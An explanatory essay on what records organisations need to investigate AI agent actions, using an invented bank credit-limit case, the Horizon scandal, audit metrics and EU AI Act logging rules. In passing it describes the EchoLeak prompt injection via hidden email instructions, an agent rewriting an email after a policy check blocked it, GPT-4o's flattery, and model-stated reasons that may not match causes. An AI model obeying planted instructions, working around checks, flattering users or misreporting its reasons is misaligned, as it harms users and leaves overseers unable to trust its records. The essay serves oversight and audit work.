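# Accountability records for AI agents whose actions depend on retrieved content and configuration

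## How responsibility is traced for software, for people and for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to reach a goal someone has given it. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software to search documents, read a customer's file, send an email or change a figure in a database. When an agent does something harmful or against the rules, an investigator has to establish what happened, what caused it and who is responsible. They work from an accountability record, the stored evidence that lets them reconstruct the action, check it against rules and attribute it.

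Organisations have long kept accountability records for the acts of their staff and the output of their programs, but their established ways of using these records don't work well for agents. An agent may act differently on the same request from one day to the next because someone has edited its instructions or moved it to a newer model, because a search returned a different document, or because another agent it relies on gave a different answer.

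The lending case, an invented example, shows the difficulty. A clerk asks a bank's agent to process a customer's application. The agent retrieves a lending policy page that the bank replaced a month earlier and gets the customer's correct credit score, 710, from a scoring agent. It then raises the customer's credit limit from 5,000 to 15,000 euros, though the current policy page caps the limit at 8,000. Twelve days earlier, the bank had also changed the agent's configuration, which is everything set before a run that shapes behaviour: instructions, model version, sampling settings, tool list, permissions and surrounding code. The change, from version 2.2 to version 2.3, removed an instruction to ask a human before setting any limit above 10,000 euros.

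The bank's database records this change only as "limit: 5,000 to 15,000". The entry would be the same if the clerk had typed in the new figure or a fixed rule had set it. Many systems would also record the time and an account name, but this helps less than one might expect because an agent often works under the account of the person who started it. If a rule or a clerk made the change, an investigator at least knows how to trace it further from that entry.

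### Software: the code and the input

Suppose a fixed rule made the change by giving any customer with a score of 700 or more a limit of 15,000. Such a program is deterministic, meaning that the same version with the same input always gives the same output. If *f* is the program, *v* its version and *x* everything it takes in, including the stored data it reads, then the output is *f<sub>v</sub>(x)*, whether it runs on the day of the fault or a year later.

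An investigator finds out which version was running, recovers the input, runs the program again and gets 15,000 again. The investigator then steps through the code to find the line containing the rule, and tries older versions to find the change that introduced it. The code's version history usually records who made that change and when. Responsibility then goes to whoever wrote the rule, changed it, or ran it on cases it wasn't meant for. Timing and network failures also affect what real programs do, but engineers treat those as further inputs to capture or as defects to remove.

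A bare log line can be enough for software if the code and the input still exist and the person who needs them can get them, but neither condition can be assumed. The best-known failure in Britain concerns Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office pursued the subpostmaster who ran it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous eleven years.

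Horizon was ordinary software, so someone with the right version of the code, the branch's transactions and the list of known defects could have looked for the fault in the usual way. The accused subpostmasters did not have them. In 2019 a High Court judge, ruling on a civil claim by subpostmasters, found that defects in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, had been able to alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024.

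Responsibility is harder to trace when the records are gone, as happened with Capture, an older Post Office program that ran on single machines from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Campaigners and former users had to piece together how the program had worked. At the time of the debate, the first appeal by someone convicted on Capture evidence was heading to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

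### The legal presumption that computers work

English law made the position of the accused harder, at least on paper. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the change. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The document was also inadmissible if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without replacement. Since 2000 courts in England and Wales have instead applied a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the time.

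A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and whoever relies on the evidence then has to prove that it did not. Showing this is difficult because evidence of a malfunction is usually inside the system, which the other side holds. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how a person could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

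The legal presumption that computers are reliable has a less certain role in the Horizon disaster than the debate around it suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post by a writer who has followed the affair, mentions no known subpostmaster's case, civil or criminal, in which anyone quoted the presumption. The post also accepts that defendants face an extremely hard task when a court expects them to disprove a computer's figures. The habit of trusting computers may have done more harm than the doctrine did, and changing the doctrine would not by itself give defendants access to log files.

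Reform of the presumption has been slow. The ministry took evidence from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and others proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that, according to Parallel Parliament, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable. A softer version, proposed on 10 March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew this version too, after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, left those talks with the impression that the government meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He was willing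 to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that this route leaves the presumption in place. UK Parliament lists the resulting Act under 8 May 2026.

Ministers of both main parties had resisted changing the burden of proof. In statements that Baroness Kidron read out, they argued that almost every criminal case now relies on a computer somewhere, so a change could slow down every prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Arbuthnot replied that other countries manage, citing a letter from the minister herself. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process of authentication. These one-line summaries do not establish how often French or German courts test the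 software, but they do suggest that a stricter starting point is workable.

The ministry proposes that any reform cover evidence that software generates, expressly including artificial intelligence, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. This boundary matters for agents because an agent's run contains both. In the lending case, the agent fetched the policy page and software generated the new credit limit, but nobody can assess the limit without the page.

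### People: a duty, reasons and questions

If the clerk had typed in 15,000, the investigator would start with the clerk's name instead of trying to rerun the process. The bank's rules set out what a clerk may approve, so the investigator could establish what duty the clerk had and who supervised the work. The file may include the clerk's reasons. If it doesn't, the investigator can ask for them, and can question the clerk further when an answer doesn't fit the documents. If the clerk says "the policy page allowed it", the investigator can check that against the page.

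Repeating a decision plays almost no part in tracing a clerk's responsibility for it, because the clerk now knows how it turned out and will not look at the file in the same way again. A colleague's review of the same file can help show whether the decision was reasonable, but not why the clerk made it.

The reasons people give for their own actions can be unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected experiments in which people were confidently wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour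 as an onlooker would, from general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what researchers ask and when. In their account, people report fairly well on thoughts they had in mind during a task, but badly on influences they never noticed. This limits the finding but doesn't help an investigator much, because investigators usually arrive weeks later and want to know about the influences nobody noticed.

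People can be held accountable even when they cannot reliably explain their own decisions, because accountability does not depend on introspection alone. The clerk's duty comes with the post, whether or not the clerk can explain the decision, and a wrong or missing explanation can itself be a breach. The documents on file provide a separate check, and the clerk can face personal consequences.

### What happens in an agent run

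An agent works in a loop. A language model takes in text and generates more text; ordinary code around the model turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. The full text that the model receives at one step is its context. In the lending case the loop goes like this:

1. The clerk sends the request. The surrounding code assembles the first context from the instructions in configuration 2.3, a description of each available tool, and the request itself.
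2. The model generates a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it is a search of the bank's policies. The model has no direct contact with the bank's systems. The surrounding code picks up the call, checks that the agent has permission and runs the search.
3. The search returns the outdated page. The code adds the page to the context and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
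4. The model generates a call to the scoring agent, which returns 710. The code adds that as well.
5. From a context that now holds the instructions, the request, the old page and the score, the model generates a call to set the limit at 15,000. The code carries it out, and the database writes its one line.
6. The model generates a closing message to the clerk with no tool call in it, and the run ends.

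The model retains nothing between steps except what the code puts back into the context. This helps an investigator because the context at step 5, for example, is everything the model had to work with at that step. But that text disappears when the run ends unless someone has arranged to store it.

Configuration takes effect before the clerk types anything. The change from 2.2 to 2.3 removed a plain-language instruction, which somebody may have regarded as tidying up, and the effect went unseen until a case had a limit above 10,000. No programmer had to change a rule in the code. The model version is also part of the configuration, and a change to it may come from outside the bank, from the provider (the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market).

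Retrieved content arrives during the run, at step 3. In a conventional program, the code determines in advance what a piece of data can do, such as when it compares a score with 700. The policy page has no such fixed role, because it reaches the model as text alongside the bank's own instructions and can steer the next action much as an instruction would. An outdated page is therefore more like an outdated rule than a typing error in a customer's file, but the people who maintain the agent may never look at the document store that holds it.

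The call to the scoring agent is a delegated call. The clerk gave the agent a task, and the agent passed part of it to another agent, which ran under its own instructions and model. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the record of such a call can be incomplete. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that B picked the add-on during the run. It therefore lacks the authority chain, the ordered list of who granted authority, who passed it on and who carried out the action. In the lending case the delegated call did no harm, since the score was right, but the database line doesn't show that either, so an investigator would have to rule out the call as a cause.

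The remaining part is the model's judgment, meaning its choices among the available actions where no rule in the code fixed the answer. It chose which policies to search for, did not look for a newer version of the page, and chose the figure 15,000. Running the model again on an identical context may produce a different choice because of sampling and hardware effects. The model can also generate an explanation of what it did, but how far to trust that explanation is a separate question.

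Judgment also means that how an agent reaches an action can matter as much as the action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, or that the agent then rewrote the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them.

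These influences interacted. If the search had returned the current page, the agent would probably have stayed at or below 8,000, and the missing instruction would have made no difference. If configuration 2.2 had still been in force, the agent would probably have stopped to ask, and a person might have noticed the old page. Both results are only probable because a model does not always follow its instructions. Either change might have prevented the outcome, and different departments are likely to be responsible for each. It is also hard to identify a malfunction. The search returned a page from its index, the score was correct, and the database stored the figure it received. A court could correctly presume that every computer involved was operating properly and still be no closer to explaining the outcome.

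### The three kinds of actor compared

| | Deterministic software | A person | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What explains the act | The code version and the input | The person's duty, the information they had and their reasons | The model's judgment on a particular context, which configuration, retrieved content and delegated calls had shaped |
| What an investigator can repeat | The whole run, with the same result | Very little; a colleague can review the same file | Each step, if the context and configuration survive, though the result may vary |
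| Who can answer questions | Whoever wrote, changed or ran the code | The person who decided, and their supervisor | The people who configured, supplied, deployed or instructed the agent; the agent can generate an account but owes no duty |
| What record suffices | The version, the input and the log line | A name, the limits of their authority, the file and their stated reasons | The configuration in force, the text of each context, the calls to other agents and their results, and the authority chain |

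The last column is needed, even though an agent is software, because the method for software only partly works on an agent. If the bank had stored the exact context at step 5, kept the same model available and fixed the sampling, an engineer could run the step again and might well get 15,000. But rerunning the step would not explain the figure. With the fixed rule, repeating the run came close to explaining it, because the engineer could trace the result to a line of code that said what to do with a score of 710. The agent's figure traces back to a very large set of numerical weights, in which nobody can point to a rule about credit limits. To learn what caused the figure, the engineer has to alter something, such as the page or the missing instruction, and see whether the figure changes. The version number and the clerk's request were enough to trace the rule's result, but they are not enough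 to begin this kind of test.

An AI agent at a bank cannot account for a past action the way a clerk can. Asking it why it acted starts a new run with a new context, and possibly a newer configuration, so its answer, however fluent, does not come from whatever produced the original action. The agent also has no job to lose and no duty that a wrong answer would breach. Somebody at the bank has both, and the record has to lead to that person.

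### Decision provenance

Researchers had worked on part of this problem before today's AI agents existed. In computing, provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. Scientists use it so that others can reproduce a result from the same data and processing steps. *Decision Provenance* (2018; journal version 2019), by Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval, applied the idea to accountability. They were concerned that automated decisions increasingly come from chains of connected systems with different owners, where no one party can see the whole chain. They proposed recording the data flows and connections that lead to a decision, the parties involved, and the decision's downstream effects. The record would support investigation and redress afterwards and let operators spot risks early. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), which covers networked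 devices, restates the proposal and adds contextual details worth keeping, including system configurations and the state of the workflow.

That proposal already includes much of what an agent's record needs, including the requirement to follow data from one organisation to the next. In the lending case, it would lead an investigator to the old policy page, to the scoring agent and, if the bank had kept the contextual details, to configuration 2.3. It is weaker at explaining the agent's judgment. A provenance record shows that the page reached the agent before the limit went up, but the data flow would look the same whether the page decided the matter or had no effect on what the model did.

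## Deciding which questions the record must answer

Many agent systems already keep logs, but engineers usually design them for debugging, so they record which tool ran, how long it took and whether it returned an error. A bank could keep such logs for years and still not know whether anyone had approved the limit of 15,000 euros. *Data provenance, curation and quality in metrology* (2021), a work on record-keeping in the science of measurement, warns that people can collect a great deal of provenance data and learn nothing from it, and advises them to decide what the data is for before they record any. A factory that wants to find its bottlenecks, for example, needs the start and end time of each activity.

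The choice of questions has to come early because it is hard to reverse. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that is missing from every log entry and left no trace elsewhere.

A record's designers have to choose which questions it must answer, because recording everything in the finest detail would cost more, store more of the customers' private data, and still leave some questions open. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who has to reconstruct why an agent acted. An ordinary log of calls already shows what material the agent took in and what it produced, but finer logging would not show whether the action depended on that material. They therefore advise logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to repeat runs with something altered, and on people who judge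 by a fixed standard whether evidence supports a claim.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence needed. They distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can establish whether the system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it and assigning responsibility. If a bank's system didn't keep enough evidence of a run, hiring better auditors after a dispute won't make that run auditable.

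The claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability depends on defining accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. A bank could instead promise to bear the loss from every limit its agent sets, without investigating any of them. The customer would get compensation, but the bank wouldn't learn whether to repair its document store or its instructions.

They write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*) and give each part two metrics:

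| Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action, *s* | What happened? | Coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Fidelity: the share of needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Context, *c* | In what circumstances? | The share of the run's phases that the record covers; the total length of the missing phases |
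| Compliance, *ν* | Did the action follow the rules? | The share of rules that the record can decide; the delay between a violation and the moment when the record reveals it |
| Responsibility, *r* | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; the average length of chain recovered |
| Integrity, *σ* | Is the record trustworthy? | The level of protection, from 0 (none) through append-only storage and linked entries to 3 (digital signatures); the time it takes to verify the record |

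In the lending case, suppose three actions matter under the bank's rules: the policy search, the call to the scoring agent and the change of limit. The database line covers only the change of limit, so coverage is 1/3. If reconstructing that change takes four fields (the old limit, the new limit, the time and the caller) and the line records only the two limits, fidelity is 2/4. A log that listed all three tool names but none of the values would score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

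A phase is a part of the run, such as a retry or a wait for approval. A record that covers nine in ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, so the second metric measures the total length of the gaps. Neither metric alone shows whether a missing phase never happened or wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

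The responsibility metrics measure the recovered chain from whoever carried out the action back towards whoever asked for it, stopping at the first gap. If the bank's agent works under the clerk's account, the log may record the clerk's name but not the agent's. The recovered chain then has length zero, even though the clerk's name is correct.

A run counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics reach the organisation's thresholds. The other three (detection delay, average chain length and verification time) describe how well auditing works once it is possible. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. A high coverage score can also mislead, because coverage gives every action equal weight. A run with 99 recorded searches and one unrecorded change to a limit would score 0.99.

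### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The compliance part applies only to rules that a program can check, such as "a human must approve limits above 10,000". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer does not qualify, because checking it requires a judgment about meaning. An auditor who checks a rule *π* against a record *L* can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record has too little information to decide. Nian and colleagues call this last result undecidable and write it as ⊥.

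Their proposition gives a sufficient condition for this. Let *F<sub>π</sub>* be the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and *S<sub>π</sub>* the steps of the run that could supply them. If at least one field in *F<sub>π</sub>* is missing from the record of every step in *S<sub>π</sub>*, then *π*(*L*) = ⊥. By definition, a record decides a rule only if the fields recovered from all those steps together include everything in *F<sub>π</sub>*, and a field missing from every step is also missing from the combined set. The condition doesn't depend on the number of logged events, so more entries of the same kind cannot help.

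Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and the proof does little more than spell out a definition, but the lending case shows why it matters. The approval rule needs two fields, the new limit and whether a human approved it. Suppose the bank's log records the customer, the time, the old limit and the new limit for every change, but has no approval field. The entry would be the same whether the clerk phoned a supervisor who agreed to the 15,000 or nobody asked for approval. No method that works from the log alone could tell these cases apart, even with ten million more entries about other customers.

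A record of the configuration would help a little by showing that version 2.3 no longer told the agent to ask a human, which makes an approval less likely. But the clerk might have phoned the supervisor without any prompting, so the bank could suspect that there was no approval without being able to confirm it.

The bank can use the same log to check a different rule if it also archives its policy pages with their dates. The log entry and the archive together would show that 15,000 was above the cap of 8,000 in force that day. The evidence would then be enough to check one of the two rules, which gives a score of 0.5. The bank could prove that the agent broke the cap but not whether a supervisor had agreed to it, which matters a good deal to the clerk.

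The proposition is cruder than necessary because it treats a rule as a whole. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) had already worked on incomplete logs, mainly for privacy law, in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. Their algorithm also allows for facts that are true, false or unknown, but it checks as much of a rule as the log permits and returns the rest as a smaller rule to check later. At the bank, it would pass every change that sets a limit of 10,000 or less, since those need no approval. For higher limits, it would return one open condition, whether a human approved the change, and the bank could then look for emails or call records. For the 84 clauses on sending health information in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, they estimated that the algorithm could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A missing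 field may therefore leave a smaller gap than the proposition suggests, but at the bank that gap includes all the high limits the rule is meant to control.

The remedy is to add an approval field that the software must fill in for every change of limit, entering "none" when nobody approved. Otherwise, a blank could mean either that nobody approved the change or that the software failed to write the entry.

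### A scan of six open-source projects

To show how far existing agents fall short, Nian and colleagues used a security scanner that three of them had helped to build. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes it as a tool that reads an agent's code and configuration files without running the agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings in six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

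Nian and colleagues infer the state of auditability from these security findings. They argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that a system whose agents don't authenticate one another cannot support claims about responsibility. The worry is reasonable, but a tool's security doesn't determine how completely it logs its calls. In the lending case, nobody attacked the bank's agent, and a security scan could have found nothing wrong with it while the approval field was missing.

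It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real flaws. The scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws on its developers' own benchmark and raised 6 false alarms. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing tool, reports a manual check of the scanner's findings on two other projects. The check confirmed none in Langflow and three in Aider. Some of the false alarms were dummy keys in test files. Nian and colleagues used a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting set aside 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose.

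A direct test would be to run the agents, collect their logs and count how many of an organisation's rules the logs contain enough information to check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of this kind, though they tested recording during a run and recovery from missing logs in separate experiments.

### What incident investigators need

The five-part verdict does not include a cause. In the lending case, a complete verdict might be that the agent raised the limit to 15,000, in a run under configuration 2.3, in violation of the cap, at the clerk's request, according to a signed record. The bank would still not know whether the old page or the missing instruction caused the increase.

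Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from causes. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to the final error. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from the agent's design and development and stay the same from one use to the next, such as training data, standing instructions and the surrounding code. In the lending case, the bank had removed an instruction.
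- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or bad information. Here the search returned a page that the bank had replaced.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled its inputs, such as overlooking or misinterpreting something. Here the agent relied on the page without looking for a newer one. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

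They then match each kind of evidence to the causes it can test. Change logs help test system factors, and retrieved information and the state of the tools help test contextual ones. The reasoning text a model generates before an action can help test all three groups, although it does not always reflect what produced the action.

Their recommendations also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask. A report should give the exact model and system version, details of the tools, and logs with sensitive material removed. The company should keep the full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, the change logs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

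EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates the need for such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described the attack, but outsiders had no activity logs, reasoning text or change logs to explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and still followed them. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot properly judge whether the fix was adequate.

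Even good records may not explain why a system behaved as it did. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its own system, but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

Ezell and colleagues ask for version histories, tool states and access to the model for reconstruction, which the five-part verdict does not spell out, but their lists do not include human approvals or protection against tampering. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a shorter minimum: changes in the agent's state, its activity, its decisions and escalations, and its interactions with people. That list would probably have filled the gap in the bank's record of approvals, but it has no separate entry for the text of retrieved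 pages. None of these authors tested whether the recommended records help investigators reach better conclusions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage and warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

### Measuring whether a record is complete

Wang and colleagues found no agreed way for a bank to calculate how good its records are, despite the formulas for coverage and fidelity. The works they surveyed had no settled definition for the completeness of a trace (a record of the steps of one run and of which step triggered which), the accuracy of its links, the share of real dependencies it captures, or the consistency of its timing.

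Completeness is the hardest of these to measure, because calculating the share of actions a log contains requires knowing how many took place, including those the log missed. The coverage metric of Nian and colleagues has the same problem. An organisation can run the agent in a test environment that records everything and compare the ordinary log with the full one, but this gives only an estimate of completeness for live runs.

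Accuracy is difficult because competent people can disagree about what depended on what. One reviewer of the lending case might list the score of 710 as an influence on the new limit because it was in the context. Another might leave it out because the agent could have chosen 15,000 without it. Timing is easier because a program can check a record for contradictions, such as a document used after it was withdrawn. If the bank had stored the date it replaced each policy page, that check would have flagged the old page immediately.

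Wang and colleagues found their material by following citations from fifteen starting works, and no second reader independently checked their classifications, so they may have missed measures used elsewhere. Their distinction between three origins of a recorded link is useful even without agreed metrics. The software around the agent can log a link as it happens, for example that the old page entered the context. A person or program can infer a link afterwards, for example that the page led to the figure of 15,000. The agent can also declare a link, for example by citing the page as the reason for the limit in its closing message to the clerk. A declared link is the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a page that had no effect on its action. Claims about which agent or step was responsible for an outcome are also inferences, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise.

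### The records to keep

An organisation can answer most of these questions from five types of record. The table below has no row for compliance because an auditor determines it by comparing the records with the rules in force. The organisation has to protect the records in every row against tampering.

| Type of record | Question it answers | In the lending case | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
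| Configuration | Which instructions, model version, settings, tools and permissions were in force? | Version 2.3, without the instruction to ask a human | Whether the missing instruction changed the outcome |
| Retrieved content | What text entered the context, from where, and in which version? | The full text of the replaced policy page | Whether the page influenced the figure |
| Delegation | Who asked whom to do what, on whose authority, and what came back? | The clerk's request, the agent's call to the scoring agent, and the score of 710 | Whether the score was correct, or whether it affected the limit |
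| Reasons and human involvement | What reasons did the agent generate, and did a person approve the action? | The agent's closing message, and an approval field with a name or "none" | Whether the stated reasons match what produced the action, or how carefully a person checked it |
| Effects | What changed outside the agent? | A credit limit of 5,000 before the run and 15,000 after it | Why the limit changed, or who is responsible |

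## What the law requires to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires only some of these records and does not yet require banks to keep most of them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the lending case, if the customer is a private individual, the scoring agent falls under Annex III because it assesses a person's creditworthiness. The bank's agent, which turned the score into a credit limit, probably does too.

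The bank's duties also depend on its role. It is a provider if it developed the agent and put it into service under its own name, and a deployer if it uses an agent that another company supplies.

### The logging duty and its three purposes

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives three purposes for which the logs must capture relevant events:

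- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose;
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The purposes for which the law requires records do not include finding out what caused a particular decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) traces each purpose to the article that defines it and finds no requirement to record what individual components did. A provider could therefore log enough to notice that an agent's error rate was rising but still be unable to tell which document or tool call had determined a customer's limit.

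The Act lists minimum log content for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, these logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit assessment. A similar list would have covered the document store the agent searched, the page it used, and the person who approved the limit.

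### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. Mahale points out that the retention period for the documentation is twenty times the minimum for the logs.

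The factor compares a fixed period with a minimum, since the retention period for logs must also suit the system's purpose and other laws can change it. Banks keep these logs as part of their records under financial-services law, often for several years. The documentation cannot replace a missing log. It must describe how the software components feed into one another, so it would show that the bank's agent consults a policy store, but not that the agent received an outdated page on a particular day. If the customer fell into arrears a year after the increase, the bank might still have a full description of its agent but no log of the run.

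The words "under their control" leave another gap. If an outside company operates the scoring agent, neither the bank nor that company has to keep the other's logs, so nobody has to keep a complete record of the run.

### The calendar after the 2026 amendment

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the Official Journal published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the definition of high-risk systems, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. According to Recital 40, they were postponed because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late.

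| Article | Duty | Who has it | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Keep technical documentation for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep logs for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Monitor the system in use and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
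| 73 | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to a person it affects | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

For AI in Annex I products, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 73 requires a provider to investigate after reporting a serious incident. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, so restoring an old instruction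 before then could break the law.

Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation (Article 86) and providers have a duty to investigate (Article 73), but nobody has to keep the logs needed for either. The dates support this, but another part of the amendment makes it doubtful for systems already in use. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems placed on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. If the date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, which is the natural reading, Articles 73 and 86 don't apply to any credit-scoring system now in use either.

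The exemption can also be read more narrowly. Recital 39 describes it as covering systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and Articles 73 and 86 began to apply in August 2026. On this reading, a bank that launched its agent in October 2026 might owe explanations, but one that launched it in 2025 would not.

The exemption may matter more than the sixteen months because it has no end date for private companies. An agent that a bank puts into service before December 2027 could run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires, provided its design doesn't change significantly. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent to a substantial modification. Removing an instruction to consult a human might count as one, if it weakened the human oversight that the Act requires. To rely on the exemption, the bank would need a history of the agent's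 configurations showing that no such change had been made.

The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, power to order companies to keep data and documents that it needs to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. It does not cover AI that banks provide as part of their regulated services.

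### Who specifies what a log must contain

The EU usually leaves technical detail to standards bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this practice to 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. A standard might therefore specify the log content that Article 12 leaves out.

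Mahale looked for that content in the Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies and didn't find it. The Act leaves the detail to a standard, but the request's passage on logging calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12" of the Act and adds no elements of its own.

The argument is right about the two documents, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Under the New Approach, a request need not contain the technical answer, because working that out is the standards bodies' job. Mahale notes that the same wording recurs throughout the request and accepts that the finished standard could supply what is missing, but argues that no binding text would have required it to.

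The European standards body CEN opened its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) for comment on 28 May 2026. The draft is on sale and its opening clauses are free to read, although Mahale assumed that drafts at this stage were unavailable to the public. Those clauses define traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

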